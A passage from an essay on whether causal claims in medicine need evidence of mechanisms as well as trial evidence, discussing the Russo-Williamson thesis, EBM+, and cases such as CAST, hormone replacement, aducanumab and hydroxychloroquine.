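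IARC's *Non-ionizing radiation, part 2* (2013) gives the results. INTERPHONE, the larger study, compared 2,708 people who had glioma with 2,972 who did not. The odds ratio for regular users was 0.81, an apparent protective effect that was probably due partly to who agreed to participate. The ratio rose above 1 only in the tenth of users with the most call time, at least 1,640 hours, where it was 1.40. A Swedish study found a ratio of 1.3 for users overall and 2.5 for those with more than 2,000 hours. The evidence of mechanism was weak. Radio waves carry too little energy to damage DNA directly, and in many of the laboratory studies that found damage, heating of the cells had probably caused it. The working group put radio waves in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans".

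In Williamson's account, IARC considered chance or bias the most likely explanation because the evidence had failed to establish a mechanism. But IARC gave other reasons. The majority rated the human evidence as "limited" because INTERPHONE's associations were rather weak and did not match the Swedish ones. They also thought that bias alone could not explain the findings and that a causal interpretation was possible. A minority wanted a lower rating because risk in INTERPHONE did not rise steadily with exposure, a large Danish cohort showed no excess of tumors, and national tumor rates had not risen along with phone use. All these reasons concern difference-making evidence. The correlation itself was in doubt, so a mechanism was not the only thing missing.

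IARC has not revised the classification. In March 2024 its advisers recommended a new evaluation as a high priority for the later part of 2025–29. In *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*, Berrington de González, Masten, Bhatti and colleagues (2024) give new studies of cancer in humans and animals as reasons, but not new mechanistic evidence. Germany's Competence Centre for Electromagnetic Fields, KEMF (2026), expected the evaluation by 2029. IARC's newsletter of July 2026 lists meetings up to October 2027, but none on radio waves.

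Meanwhile, the evidence for a correlation has weakened. A review of 63 studies for the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for more than ten years, according to The News International's *No link between mobile phones and brain cancer*. Pappas, in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, reports that a 2024 study of more than 250,000 people found no added risk. ARPANSA's *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer* (2026) reports that the French health agency's October 2025 appraisal found no relationship with cancer either. The flat tumor rates were therefore a fair reason for caution, as was the lack of a convincing mechanism in 2011.

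Aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, is a better example for the thesis. According to Williamson, IARC judged in 2002 that the herbs caused cancer but that the human evidence on the acid itself was limited. When IARC reviewed the acid again some years later, there was little new human evidence, but the evidence of mechanism had become strong. IARC then considered it established that the acid causes cancer, and the mechanistic evidence was clearly decisive.

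### Which mechanism, and how much evidence of it

When a committee asks for "mechanistic evidence", it may be asking for several different things. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, draws three distinctions.

The two kinds of evidence can be distinguished by type, such as laboratory work, or by object, meaning what they are evidence of. If the thesis were about types, establishing a causal claim would always require laboratory work. Williamson takes it to be about objects, so evidence from a trial can count as evidence of a mechanism.

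People can also differ about which mechanism they want evidence of. For the heart drug, the obvious mechanism runs from the blocked receptor to fewer clots. But a mechanism that causes bleeding in the brain could cancel the benefit, and a mechanism that led healthier patients to take the drug could produce the correlation without any benefit. Evidence about either matters to the causal claim, though neither is how the drug is supposed to work.

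The last distinction is how much evidence of a mechanism is needed. The evidence might only make it plausible that some mechanism exists, or it might confirm every step from pill to survival. Illari supports two weaker versions of the thesis and rejects the stronger ones. That seems right, and it means that a single counterexample is unlikely to refute every version.

### Evidential Pluralism and EBM+

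The thesis has grown into a theory called Evidential Pluralism. The University of Leeds' *Is causal inference just statistical inference?* states the theory as a requirement to establish both a "correlation claim" and a "general mechanistic claim", meaning that some mechanism of action is responsible for the correlation. A specific mechanism hypothesis, by contrast, describes features of a particular mechanism. *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* sets out five channels through which studies can support or undermine these claims, all of which the heart drug can illustrate.

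| Channel | From | To | For the heart drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Trials and other association studies | Correlation claim | 400 deaths on the drug, 500 on the dummy pill |
| C2 | Association studies | General mechanistic claim | If chance and bias can't explain the gap, something in the body must |
| M1 | Mechanistic studies | Specific mechanism hypothesis | The drug blocks a platelet receptor in the test tube |
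| M2 | Specific mechanism hypothesis | General mechanistic claim | Less clumping means fewer clots, so there is a route to fewer deaths |
| M3 | Specific mechanism hypothesis | Correlation claim | If clumping causes many of these deaths, a drop of a fifth is believable |

EBM+ is a program that puts the theory into practice. It keeps the usual appraisal of trials and adds a parallel appraisal of mechanistic studies, which Parkkinen and colleagues set out in a handbook. Reviewers first propose a mechanism and break it into steps. They then search for studies of each step and judge how suitable each study's method was, how well the researchers carried it out and how firm the results are. Next they consider the mechanism as a whole, including missing steps and other processes that could cancel the effect. They use this assessment, along with indirect evidence from the trials, to judge whether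 some suitable mechanism exists. Finally they combine that judgment with the grade for the correlation. Since the thesis requires both a correlation and a mechanism, the causal claim can be no better established than the weaker of those two claims.

The main change from the hierarchies is that a good autopsy study and a surgeon's hunch would no longer share the bottom rank. A reviewer would give the autopsy study credit for the step it confirms and give the hunch very little. But the procedure takes more work, and critics worry that its results depend too much on the reviewers' choices. They also argue that mechanistic studies are especially open to bias, which *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* disputes. *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* extends the theory beyond medicine to sociology, economics, political science and law.

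### Semmelweis, soot and cigarettes

In one clinic of Vienna's maternity hospital, where doctors and medical students delivered the babies, 11.4% of the mothers died in 1846, mostly of childbed fever. In the neighboring clinic, where midwives delivered them, 2.8% died. The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis concluded that the doctors and students were carrying something from the dissecting room to the delivery beds. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 about 1.3% of the mothers died in each clinic. Many leading doctors rejected his explanation, and handwashing became standard only after work on germs by Louis Pasteur and others.

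Russo and Williamson count this case in their favor because the correlation was known, but physicians did not regard the causal claim as established until they had a mechanism. The philosopher Alex Broadbent disagrees. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), he argues that Semmelweis had established that handwashing prevents the fever before anyone discovered the mechanism.

If the thesis requires only that some mechanism exist, the Semmelweis case gives it little support. Semmelweis had a comparison between clinics, a large drop in deaths after a deliberate change, and a rough idea of how the disease spread. Together these were good evidence that *some* mechanism led from unwashed hands to fever. His opponents lacked the details of that mechanism, but by the standard of 2019 they had no good reason to wait for them. Their resistance therefore shows at most that doctors have sometimes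 demanded more than the thesis requires.

Other cases look more like counterexamples. Howick points out that doctors accepted soot as a cause of scrotal cancer long before anyone knew that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot, played a part. The best-known case is smoking and lung cancer. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians in London considered whether something else, such as an inherited tendency, might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. It concluded that smoking itself was a cause, although nobody had yet worked out how smoke produces a tumor. It proposed public education and limits on smoking in public places.

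The better defense of the thesis is that the population studies had already shown that some mechanism must exist, though not what it was. Another defense is that the College was only being cautious and had not established the causal claim, but this is hard to believe because the College stated the claim outright and recommended costly measures based on it.

Donald Gillies, a co-author of Clarke's, would rather weaken the thesis. He argues that researchers need to establish the correlation but only to show that a mechanism is plausible, meaning that general background knowledge supports it even if nobody has tested it directly. By 1976, for example, scientists knew that cigarette smoke contained many chemicals, that some of them probably reached the lungs, and that certain chemicals could start tumors. His version probably describes what persuaded people well, but it doesn't fit the argument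 from explanation. If calling smoking a cause implies that there is a mechanism, it is odd to regard the causal claim as established and the mechanism as merely plausible.

### Whether one kind of evidence can be enough

Broadbent calls the opposite of the mechanistic approach the "black box stance". On this view, epidemiologists can and should draw causal conclusions from their data without worrying about the underlying mechanisms. A more even-handed alternative to the thesis is that researchers need at least one of the two kinds of evidence, and that either can be enough.

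Causal claims that seem to rest on mechanisms alone are less of a problem for the thesis than one might expect. We know without a randomized trial that parachutes save lives, and most of our confidence comes from physics. But people have also seen what happens to those who fall with and without parachutes, so there is some difference-making evidence. Benzo[a]pyrene is a harder case. Williamson recounts that IARC found no human studies that had measured exposure to the chemical together with cancer. But it found excellent animal studies and excellent evidence that the mechanism in humans was similar, and it considered the chemical an established human carcinogen.

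Williamson argues that the animal results and the similarity of the mechanisms together established the correlation in humans. This keeps the thesis intact, but if evidence of mechanism can establish a correlation that nobody has measured in humans, the claim that both kinds of evidence are necessary comes fairly close to the claim that either can suffice. The two sides could agree about which studies are enough and differ only over whether to describe those studies as establishing one thing or two.

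A good mechanism is not always enough to establish a causal claim. In June 2026 an IARC working group assessed three phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible. According to IARC, the mechanistic evidence was strong for all three, but the evidence of cancer in humans was inadequate, and the group classified each as only possibly carcinogenic.

### Whether the thesis adds anything to a good trial

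The same difficulty arises with trials, and here it is more serious. Suppose several teams repeat the heart trial with many more patients and all find fewer deaths on the drug. Williamson accepts that such studies can establish by themselves that the drug works. He infers that some mechanism must explain the correlation if six conditions hold:

- there are enough independent clinical studies;
- they are good enough;
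- enough of them point the same way;
- the correlation is large enough;
- other evidence rules out fishing, time trends and noncausal relationships;
- no other evidence suggests that a suitable mechanism is lacking.

The remaining explanations are that the drug affects the deaths or that the deaths affect who gets the drug. Patients received the drug before they died, so the drug must be the cause. Howick had objected that doctors accepted several treatments based on comparative studies alone. Williamson replies that this is compatible with the thesis, which requires researchers to establish two claims but allows them to use the same studies for both.

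The reply is correct, but it makes the mechanism requirement very easy to meet. Let K be the claim that the drug prevents deaths, M the claim that some mechanism leads from the drug to fewer deaths, and E the results of the trials. If K implies M, then

P(M | E) ≥ P(K | E).

If trials make K probable enough to count as established, they do the same for M. The same goes for stability, since any later evidence that overturned M would overturn K too. So trials that establish that a drug works also establish that it has a mechanism. The reasoning even seems to run in the wrong direction for the thesis. Researchers rule out the rival explanations and conclude that the drug works. Only after settling that causal question do they infer that there is a mechanism, because the drug must work somehow.

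Williamson denies that this makes the thesis trivial. He says that trials rarely meet his conditions, and among IARC's evaluations he can offer only one possible example of clinical studies being enough, concerning mists from strong inorganic acids. But IARC mostly evaluates exposures that it would be unethical to assign to people at random, so we should expect human studies alone to seldom settle its questions. Their rarely doing so is weak evidence about drugs that have been through several large randomized trials.

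He also argues that evidence of mechanism can make randomized trials unnecessary. Some newborns have lungs too immature to put enough oxygen into their blood. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) adds the oxygen with a machine outside the body. Early observational studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood in detail how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomized trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson agrees with Worrall that the trials were not needed to establish that ECMO works. A supporter of EBM can answer that an effect this large hardly needs physiology, and some already hold that very large effects can make trials unnecessary. But better nursing over the years might also have saved some babies, and knowing exactly what the machine does for the blood makes it easier to believe that it accounts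 for most of the gain.

Williamson's best argument is that evidence about mechanisms can outweigh the result of a trial. In 2001 the doctor Leonard Leibovici published a tongue-in-cheek trial of prayer for patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. Someone said the prayer in 2000, years after the patients had recovered or died. The patients in the prayer group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Hardly anyone would conclude that the prayer worked, because nothing in science allows a prayer to shorten a fever that ended years earlier. The inequality above explains why. A causal claim can never be more probable than the claim that a mechanism exists, so strong evidence against any mechanism limits how probable a trial can make the causal claim.

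One could reach the same verdict with Bayesian reasoning, by starting from a very low probability that the prayer worked. Williamson fairly objects that this starting probability is subjective, but the judgment that science leaves no room for a mechanism also needs some basis, and expressing it as a number makes it easier to see how much a trial can change it. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that works and a 5% chance of a positive result for one that doesn't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 16. If the probability that it works was already 50% based on physiology, one positive trial raises it to 94%. If the probability was only 1%, one positive trial raises it to 14%, a second to 72% and a third to 98%.

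So repeated trials can make up for weak physiology, as long as their errors are independent. If patients in all three trials could guess which treatment they were getting, that fault could have produced all three results, and the later trials would add much less than these figures imply. A test-tube experiment isn't open to that fault. This is a good reason to want evidence from outside the trials, but that evidence could come from any method that goes wrong in different ways, not only from the study of mechanisms.

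The thesis therefore requires reviewers to look for evidence outside the trials, but not to find positive evidence there. They have to look because trial results alone can't show whether other evidence counts against a mechanism. This is a stricter requirement than most of the hierarchies impose, but much weaker than the one the committee member wanted. She can't cite the thesis to reject a drug merely because its mechanism is unknown, though she can ask whether anyone has looked for evidence that the drug could not work, and whether the trials might all share a fault. How much weight the answers should get depends on how reliable physiological reasoning is, and the grommets example has already shown that a believable mechanism can mislead doctors.

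## When reasoning from mechanisms misleads

Surgeons reasoned badly about glue ear and gave children an operation that did them no good. Much the same reasoning about the heart led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed some patients. Both sides in the dispute often discuss the heart drugs, partly because they disagree about what went wrong.

### Antiarrhythmic drugs and the CAST trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Afterwards the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, may sometimes contract before it has filled. These extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, disordered electrical activity that soon kills the patient unless a shock restores a normal rhythm. Doctors also knew that heart attack survivors with many extra beats died suddenly more often than those with few.

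Several drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, and doctors inferred that the drugs would save lives. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) set out the steps of this inference in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. The patient swallows the drug, and the blood carries it to the heart, where it changes the muscle's electrical activity and makes extra beats rarer. Researchers had good evidence for each of these steps, but not for the last one, that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths.

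The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias (disturbances of the heart's rhythm) and some milder ones that caused symptoms. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them (Maloney 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

The trial in his title, CAST, was a double-blind comparison with placebo, sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. Before randomization, doctors gave the patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked with a portable monitor whether the extra beats went away. The beats went away in 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited by the end of March 1989, and the researchers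 then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. This design favored the drugs, because everyone in the comparison had already responded as the theory predicted.

The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
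| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Moricizine went into a second trial, which also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports that too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it.

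Ordinary experience with the drugs had given no warning. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the manufacturers' records on more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of such a serious effect. A doctor with 20 patients like those in CAST would expect between one and two deaths in ten months if they took the drugs, and zero or one if they didn't. Because heart attack survivors do sometimes die, the extra death would not have seemed unusual.

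Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, repeats an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War. Even if all 200,000 users had been like the patients in CAST, the drugs would have caused roughly 9,000 excess deaths in ten months. That is a serious harm, but far fewer than the roughly 47,000 Americans who died in combat in Vietnam. The estimate must either include many other drugs or be too high.

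### What a surrogate endpoint leaves out

The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of deaths. Surrogates are attractive because they change quickly. A small trial can detect a drop in extra beats within days, while CAST needed many hundreds of people to detect a difference in deaths.

A surrogate can fail because it is only a sign of the disease. If extra beats merely indicate how badly the heart is damaged, suppressing them would not change the number of deaths. In CAST, however, deaths more than doubled, so the drugs must also have done harm by another route, which counting extra beats would not detect. If suppressing extra beats did save one patient in every hundred, the drugs' other effects would have had to kill between five and six in every hundred to produce the trial's net result.

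The FDA's label already mentioned that the drugs could worsen some patients' heart rhythm, so Howick and his co-authors aren't quite right that the drugs activated an unsuspected mechanism. Maloney complains that advertisements in medical journals had minimized this risk. Doctors knew that a harmful mechanism existed but not how often it operated, and they couldn't have worked that out by reasoning about the electrical activity of heart cells.

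Maloney also points out that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, had improved survival in such patients, apparently through some effect other than suppressing extra beats. Doctors who judged drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would therefore have preferred encainide and flecainide to drugs that kept people alive.

### Sleeping babies and hormone replacement

For decades, doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts because they thought a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Later studies compared babies who had died suddenly in their sleep with other babies, and showed that sleeping on the front was much more dangerous. Deaths fell steeply after health authorities reversed the advice in the early 1990s. Howick lists the original advice among the practices that rested on a wrongly identified mechanism. Because the studies that exposed the mistake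 were observational, the case supports difference-making evidence in general rather than specifically the randomized trials at the top of the evidence hierarchy.

Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for people who want both kinds of evidence, because for a time it seemed to have both. Estrogen appeared to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely, all of which should protect the heart. Observational studies also suggested a benefit. Howick describes one that followed 2,656 hormone users and 3,437 non-users for at least ten years, and found that the users had lower death rates from every cause except cancer. Doctors prescribed the treatment widely, but in 2002 a large randomized trial suggested that it raised the risk of heart disease, stroke and breast cancer.

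The earlier studies had also found that women who did not take hormones were more likely to be murdered. Estrogen doesn't protect anyone from murder, so the two groups of women must have differed in other ways, and those differences could also explain why the women who took hormones had healthier hearts.

Many of the women in the trial were over 60, and some researchers have tried to reconcile the evidence by proposing that hormones protect women in their fifties. Howick notes that this is disputed, and that even if it is true, the trial gave good reason to think the treatment harms older women. A defender of the Russo-Williamson thesis can fairly reply that the confounded studies never established the correlation. But if so, the persuasive mechanism did not help expose the confounding, and it may well have made people less inclined to look for it.

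### Howick's diagnosis and his two conditions

Howick blames such failures on what researchers don't know and on how the body behaves. Knowledge of mechanisms is nearly always incomplete. For example, a swallowed drug has to pass through the body's metabolism, and Howick reproduces part of a standard diagram of it. According to one of the diagram's 49 explanatory notes, nobody yet knows the order in which two of the reactions take place.

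It is also hard to predict what a mechanism will do when someone interferes with it. Some drugs have paradoxical effects, helping some patients and making the same condition worse in others. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes do this. Other drugs have unexpected effects. Sildenafil disappointed as a heart drug in its first trials but caused erections, and the manufacturer sold it as Viagra.

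Most steps in a mechanism happen only some of the time. If a treatment depends on five steps, and each works in 90% of patients independently of the others, the whole sequence works in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of patients. As Howick points out, the steps usually aren't independent, so researchers can't reliably multiply the rates like this. The treatment may also act through several routes, some helpful and some harmful, which researchers then have to weigh against each other.

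Howick doesn't conclude that mechanistic reasoning is worthless. He would accept it as evidence on two conditions, which he had first proposed with Glasziou and Aronson in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010):

1. Knowledge of the mechanisms is "not incomplete", which means that researchers have identified the mechanisms linking the treatment to the outcome and established how they behave under treatment.
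2. The reasoning explicitly takes into account that these mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

Howick's example is a large goiter, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Radiation treatment is generally safe and shrinks goiters, and a smaller goiter lets more air through. Howick thinks these facts were enough to conclude that the treatment would help people breathe. Researchers still ran a trial, which confirmed that it did, and Howick questions whether the trial was ethical.

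The goiter example is convincing mainly because so little of it depends on mechanistic reasoning. Clinical studies had already shown that the treatment shrinks goiters and rarely does serious harm, so the only untested step concerned airflow through the windpipe. The antiarrhythmic drugs also had only one untested step, but it was an inference from the heart rhythm on a monitor to the risk of death, which involves most of the heart's physiology.

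The conditions are also easier to apply in hindsight. A cardiologist in 1985 might have sincerely said that the relevant mechanisms were known. The requirement to establish how those mechanisms behave *under treatment* is more useful, because to meet it she would have had to find out how often the drugs caused dangerous rhythms, but finding that out takes something very like a clinical trial.

### Stories that seem complete

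The philosopher Miriam Solomon explains why the cardiologist might have felt so sure. She argues that accounts of mechanisms are typically incomplete but "often give an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". Each step has further mechanisms behind it, and mechanisms outside the account can interfere. A list of steps from pill to survival can therefore omit a harm and still look complete. It also has no equivalent of the confidence interval in a trial report, which shows how uncertain the result is.

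*Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker-Howlett and Wilde, 2019) describes Solomon's view that knowledge of mechanisms is indispensable for proposing treatments but has no part in judging whether they work. For example, she thinks strong evidence that hormones change blood fats was weak evidence, or perhaps none, that they would prevent deaths from heart disease. She also argues that more research doesn't necessarily help, since in cystic fibrosis it mostly revealed how complicated the disease was.

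The division between proposing and judging is too sharp. Auker-Howlett and Wilde quote Solomon herself as saying that the more researchers know about mechanisms, the better they can pick out the treatments most likely to succeed. If so, learning that a drug has a well-understood mechanism should make one at least a little more confident that it works, and is therefore evidence that it does. Solomon's examples show that this evidence is often weak and that people overrate it.

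Auker-Howlett and Wilde mainly reply that her argument counts only against mechanistic reasoning used on its own. When it is combined with a trial, they say, knowledge of a mechanism can make up for what the trial lacks, and the trial shows the net effect, which the mechanism can't. Their example is hepatitis C. Doctors used to inject the antiviral protein interferon three times a week, which left patients with too little of it for two days out of seven, while the virus multiplied. Attaching a polymer to the protein makes it last longer, and patients were already known to benefit from interferon. They think both this knowledge and the trials were needed to justify switching to the longer-lasting version. But as Williamson concedes in *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, the UK's NICE cited only studies comparing outcomes when it recommended the new drug. Knowledge of the mechanism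 may have made the decision more secure, but the case doesn't show that it was necessary.

Alex Broadbent calls discovering a mechanism "a good goal, but a lousy method" of causal inference. In his view, scientists should want to know how smoking causes cancer, but they shouldn't try to find out *whether* it does by first working out how. This is good advice where a difference is easier to detect than a mechanism, as it was with smoking and with handwashing in Vienna. But knowledge of mechanisms may still help to check a result reached by other means.

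### Aducanumab

People with Alzheimer's disease have deposits of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid in their brains. Many researchers think amyloid starts the damage, in which case removing it should slow the disease. Biogen's antibody aducanumab does remove it. Biogen tested the drug in two large trials and stopped both in 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. With fuller data, one trial seemed to show slower decline on the higher dose, and the other showed no benefit.

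In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, largely because the other trial conflicted with it. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, using accelerated approval, a procedure for serious diseases that requires only an effect on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit, with a further trial to follow. The surrogate was the clearing of plaques. According to a senior FDA official cited by BioCentury, the idea of using this procedure came up only after the advisers had rejected the case based on clinical results. Three of the advisers resigned, and the drug was expected to cost about $56,000 a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why did the FDA Ignore the Science*.

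Sung and Holman (2023), in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, use the drug as a test of EBM+. They observe that philosophers on both sides mostly argue from old cases whose outcomes are known. With hindsight, it was easy to say in 2011 that the antiarrhythmic theory had been poor in 1985. Sung and Holman therefore chose a case that was still open and proposed that philosophers commit to a position before the outcome was known.

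In 2024 Biogen dropped aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, saying that it wanted to use its resources elsewhere, and ended the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. Withdrawal from the market isn't the same as failure in a trial, so it remains unclear whether clearing amyloid with this antibody helps patients. The case is better evidence about regulators, because it shows that an agency can rely on a mechanism when trial results are disappointing.

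This may not count against EBM+, because its handbook rates a causal claim by whichever is less well established, the correlation or the mechanism. The two trials of aducanumab conflicted, so the correlation between the drug and slower decline was not established. Evidence about plaques could hardly settle the matter, since the link between plaques and decline was itself in dispute. A committee that followed the handbook should have voted with the ten.

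### Monkey kidneys and human lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratory researchers found that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, stopped the new coronavirus from infecting kidney cells from African green monkeys in a dish. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* (Maziarz and Stencel, 2022) explains why the drug doesn't do the same in human lung cells. To infect the monkey cells, the virus needs an enzyme that works only in acid surroundings, and hydroxychloroquine makes the surroundings less acid. In human lung cells, the virus uses a different enzyme that doesn't depend on acidity, so the drug can't keep it out.

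The laboratory result helped to start a flood of trials. At the end of 2020 a registry listed 2,302 randomized trials aimed at COVID-19, of which 168 were testing hydroxychloroquine. Maziarz and Stencel work out what to expect from so many. If none of the treatments worked, and each trial had a 5% chance of a false positive, more than a hundred trials would report an effect by luck alone. They also give a formula for the share of positive results that are false:

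α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + π(1 − β)]

Here α is the chance that a trial of a useless drug comes out positive, π is the proportion of tested drugs that work, and 1 − β is the chance that a trial detects a drug that works. Suppose α is 5% and 1 − β is 80%. If 3% of the drugs work, 67% of the positive results are false. If better laboratory work had ruled out enough ineffective drugs to raise that proportion to 20%, only 20% of the positive results would be false. So mechanistic evidence affects how much we should trust a trial, even if it isn't used to analyze the trial's data. In this case, weak mechanistic evidence led to a great many trials of a poor candidate, some of which seemed to confirm that it worked.

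Maziarz and Stencel go further and argue that the FDA would not have authorized hydroxychloroquine if it had examined the mechanistic evidence properly. This is only partly convincing. The FDA authorized emergency use in March 2020 and withdrew the authorization in June, citing a randomized trial among its reasons. The study of lung cells came out in July, after trials had already shown that the drug did not work. In March, a careful reviewer could have objected that results from monkey kidney cells might not hold in human lungs. That would have been a good reason for caution, but the reviewer could not have known that the drug would fail.

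They also suggest that evidence against a mechanism is more reliable than evidence for one. This seems right if the claim is limited to a single mechanism. A mechanism needs every step to work, so showing that one step fails is enough to rule it out. The treatment could still work through a different mechanism, and hydroxychloroquine might still have helped in some way other than keeping the virus out of cells.

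### Whether mechanisms help industry

Howick's objection is political as well as scientific. In *Exploring the Asymmetrical Relationship Between the Power of Finance Bias and Evidence* (2019), he charges that stressing mechanisms "plays into the hands of industry". Companies would like to win approval without long trials that count deaths, and the obvious way to do that is to offer a respectable theory about a surrogate outcome. He thinks EBM+ would have supported approving the antiarrhythmic drugs.

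Andreoletti and Teira, in *Rules Versus Standards*, add an argument from law. A rule such as "approve the drug if two randomized trials are positive" leaves officials much less discretion than a standard such as "approve the drug if the evidence as a whole establishes that it works". That discretion makes the standard more expensive to apply and easier for an interested party to influence. Roig-Loscertales (2026), however, argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that there is no compelling evidence that industry funding introduces a systematic error of its own. A regulator can still prefer rules that are hard to manipulate without settling that question.

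Both sides of the debate can draw on the history of the antiarrhythmic drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) contrasts Howick's account with a fuller one by Bennett Holman. In Holman's account, cardiologists disagreed about the theory behind the drugs from the start, and one of its best-known supporters, Bernard Lown, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for extra beats. The FDA and the companies then held a conference to decide what the approval trials should measure. Its chairman, Joel Morganroth, had company support and repeatedly cut off criticism of the theory, and the meeting chose to measure extra beats instead of deaths. Companies later published the same favorable studies several times and paid for seminars for doctors.

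This supports Howick's claim that companies exploit theories about mechanisms, but it counts against the idea that rules about trials would have stopped them. The companies did run positive clinical trials, but the trials measured extra beats rather than deaths. A rule that requires two positive trials doesn't settle what the trials should measure, and whoever chooses a surrogate is relying on a mechanism, whether or not anyone reviews the evidence for it. Anyone explicitly reviewing that evidence would have had to ask how good the evidence was that suppressing extra beats prevents deaths.

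### The replies of March 2026

In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov, Wilde and Williamson argue that critics make a category error when they call mechanistic studies low quality, because such studies come in many designs and it makes no sense to give them all the same rank. They say reviewers can check each study for bias with a tool suited to its design, and develop new tools where none exist.

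This succeeds as a criticism of the hierarchies, but it doesn't answer Howick and Solomon, because they object to the inference more than to the studies. The evidence that encainide suppressed extra beats was excellent and would have passed any check for bias, yet people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

They next argue that trials and mechanistic studies tend to go wrong in different ways, so bias is a less likely explanation when they agree. That is true if the errors are independent. With hormone replacement, agreement between the two was falsely reassuring. And if one company pays for both the trials and the laboratory work, the errors may have a common source. Jones and colleagues suggest that mechanistic studies are less often funded by industry, but one of the two works they cite for this is titled "How basic scientists help the pharmaceutical industry market drugs", which casts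 doubt on the claim.

Reviewing all the relevant studies does stop reviewers from cherry-picking, as they also say, but reviewers can only include the studies they can find. In Holman's account, companies sometimes hindered the publication of unfavorable results about antiarrhythmic drugs.

The strongest reply is that Evidential Pluralism is stricter than orthodox methods, because it requires both mechanistic and difference-making evidence and also requires verdicts to be stable. The antiarrhythmic drugs should have failed this standard, since before CAST nobody had shown that patients who took them lived longer. Howick is therefore wrong about what the theory implies.

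His worry about how people would use the theory still applies, however. The theory allows evidence of mechanism to strengthen the case for a correlation, and some of its supporters want to use this to save time. Maziarz and Stencel write that good mechanistic evidence and weak clinical evidence may together justify authorizing a drug without waiting for high-quality trials. A company with a fashionable theory and one doubtful trial could use this argument to seek approval. The handbook's requirement protects patients only if reviewers refuse to accept a mechanism in place of a missing result on the outcome that matters.

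Jones and colleagues respond to the problem of discretion with the example of IARC, the cancer agency. It gives human, animal and mechanistic studies to separate groups of experts and combines their verdicts with a fixed table. It also publishes its experts' conflicts of interest and lets outsiders watch the meetings. This is a good answer to the claim that mechanistic evidence can't be handled by rules, but it does little to address concerns about the time and staff required. By Williamson's own account, one IARC evaluation of three chemicals took 35 people in four groups, about a year of preparation, an eight-day meeting and more than a year of writing up. A drug regulator might manage that for a few contested drugs but not for every decision.

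Their worked example, in which Trofimov and Williamson applied the method to laws requiring face masks during the pandemic, is less reassuring. A systematic review of randomized trials had found that masks made little or no difference. Trofimov and Williamson judged the trials too flawed to count either way, relied on a wide range of other studies, and concluded that the benefit of the laws was established. They may be right, and inconclusive trials are not evidence that masks fail. But most of the observational studies in a second review they used, which favored masks, were at critical risk of bias. Trofimov and Williamson also did not search the literature systematically or use formal tools to assess bias. Jones and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and call the exercise a proof of concept. The example gives critics no reason to stop suspecting that the method lets reviewers reach the conclusion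 they already prefer.

A track record might change the debate, but neither side has one. Jones and colleagues say it would be interesting to show, over a range of cases, that their method gives more reliable conclusions than the orthodox one, but they haven't done so. Howick, a critic, lists cases where reasoning from mechanisms failed, but he leaves out the cases where it was right, so the list can't give a failure rate. He also admits that it would be circular to assume that the trial is correct whenever it conflicts with reasoning from mechanisms. To estimate how often each method misleads, someone would have to record its conclusions before the results come in, as Sung and Holman proposed, and do so for far more than one drug.

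## Treatments accepted before anyone knew how they worked: lithium and general anesthetics

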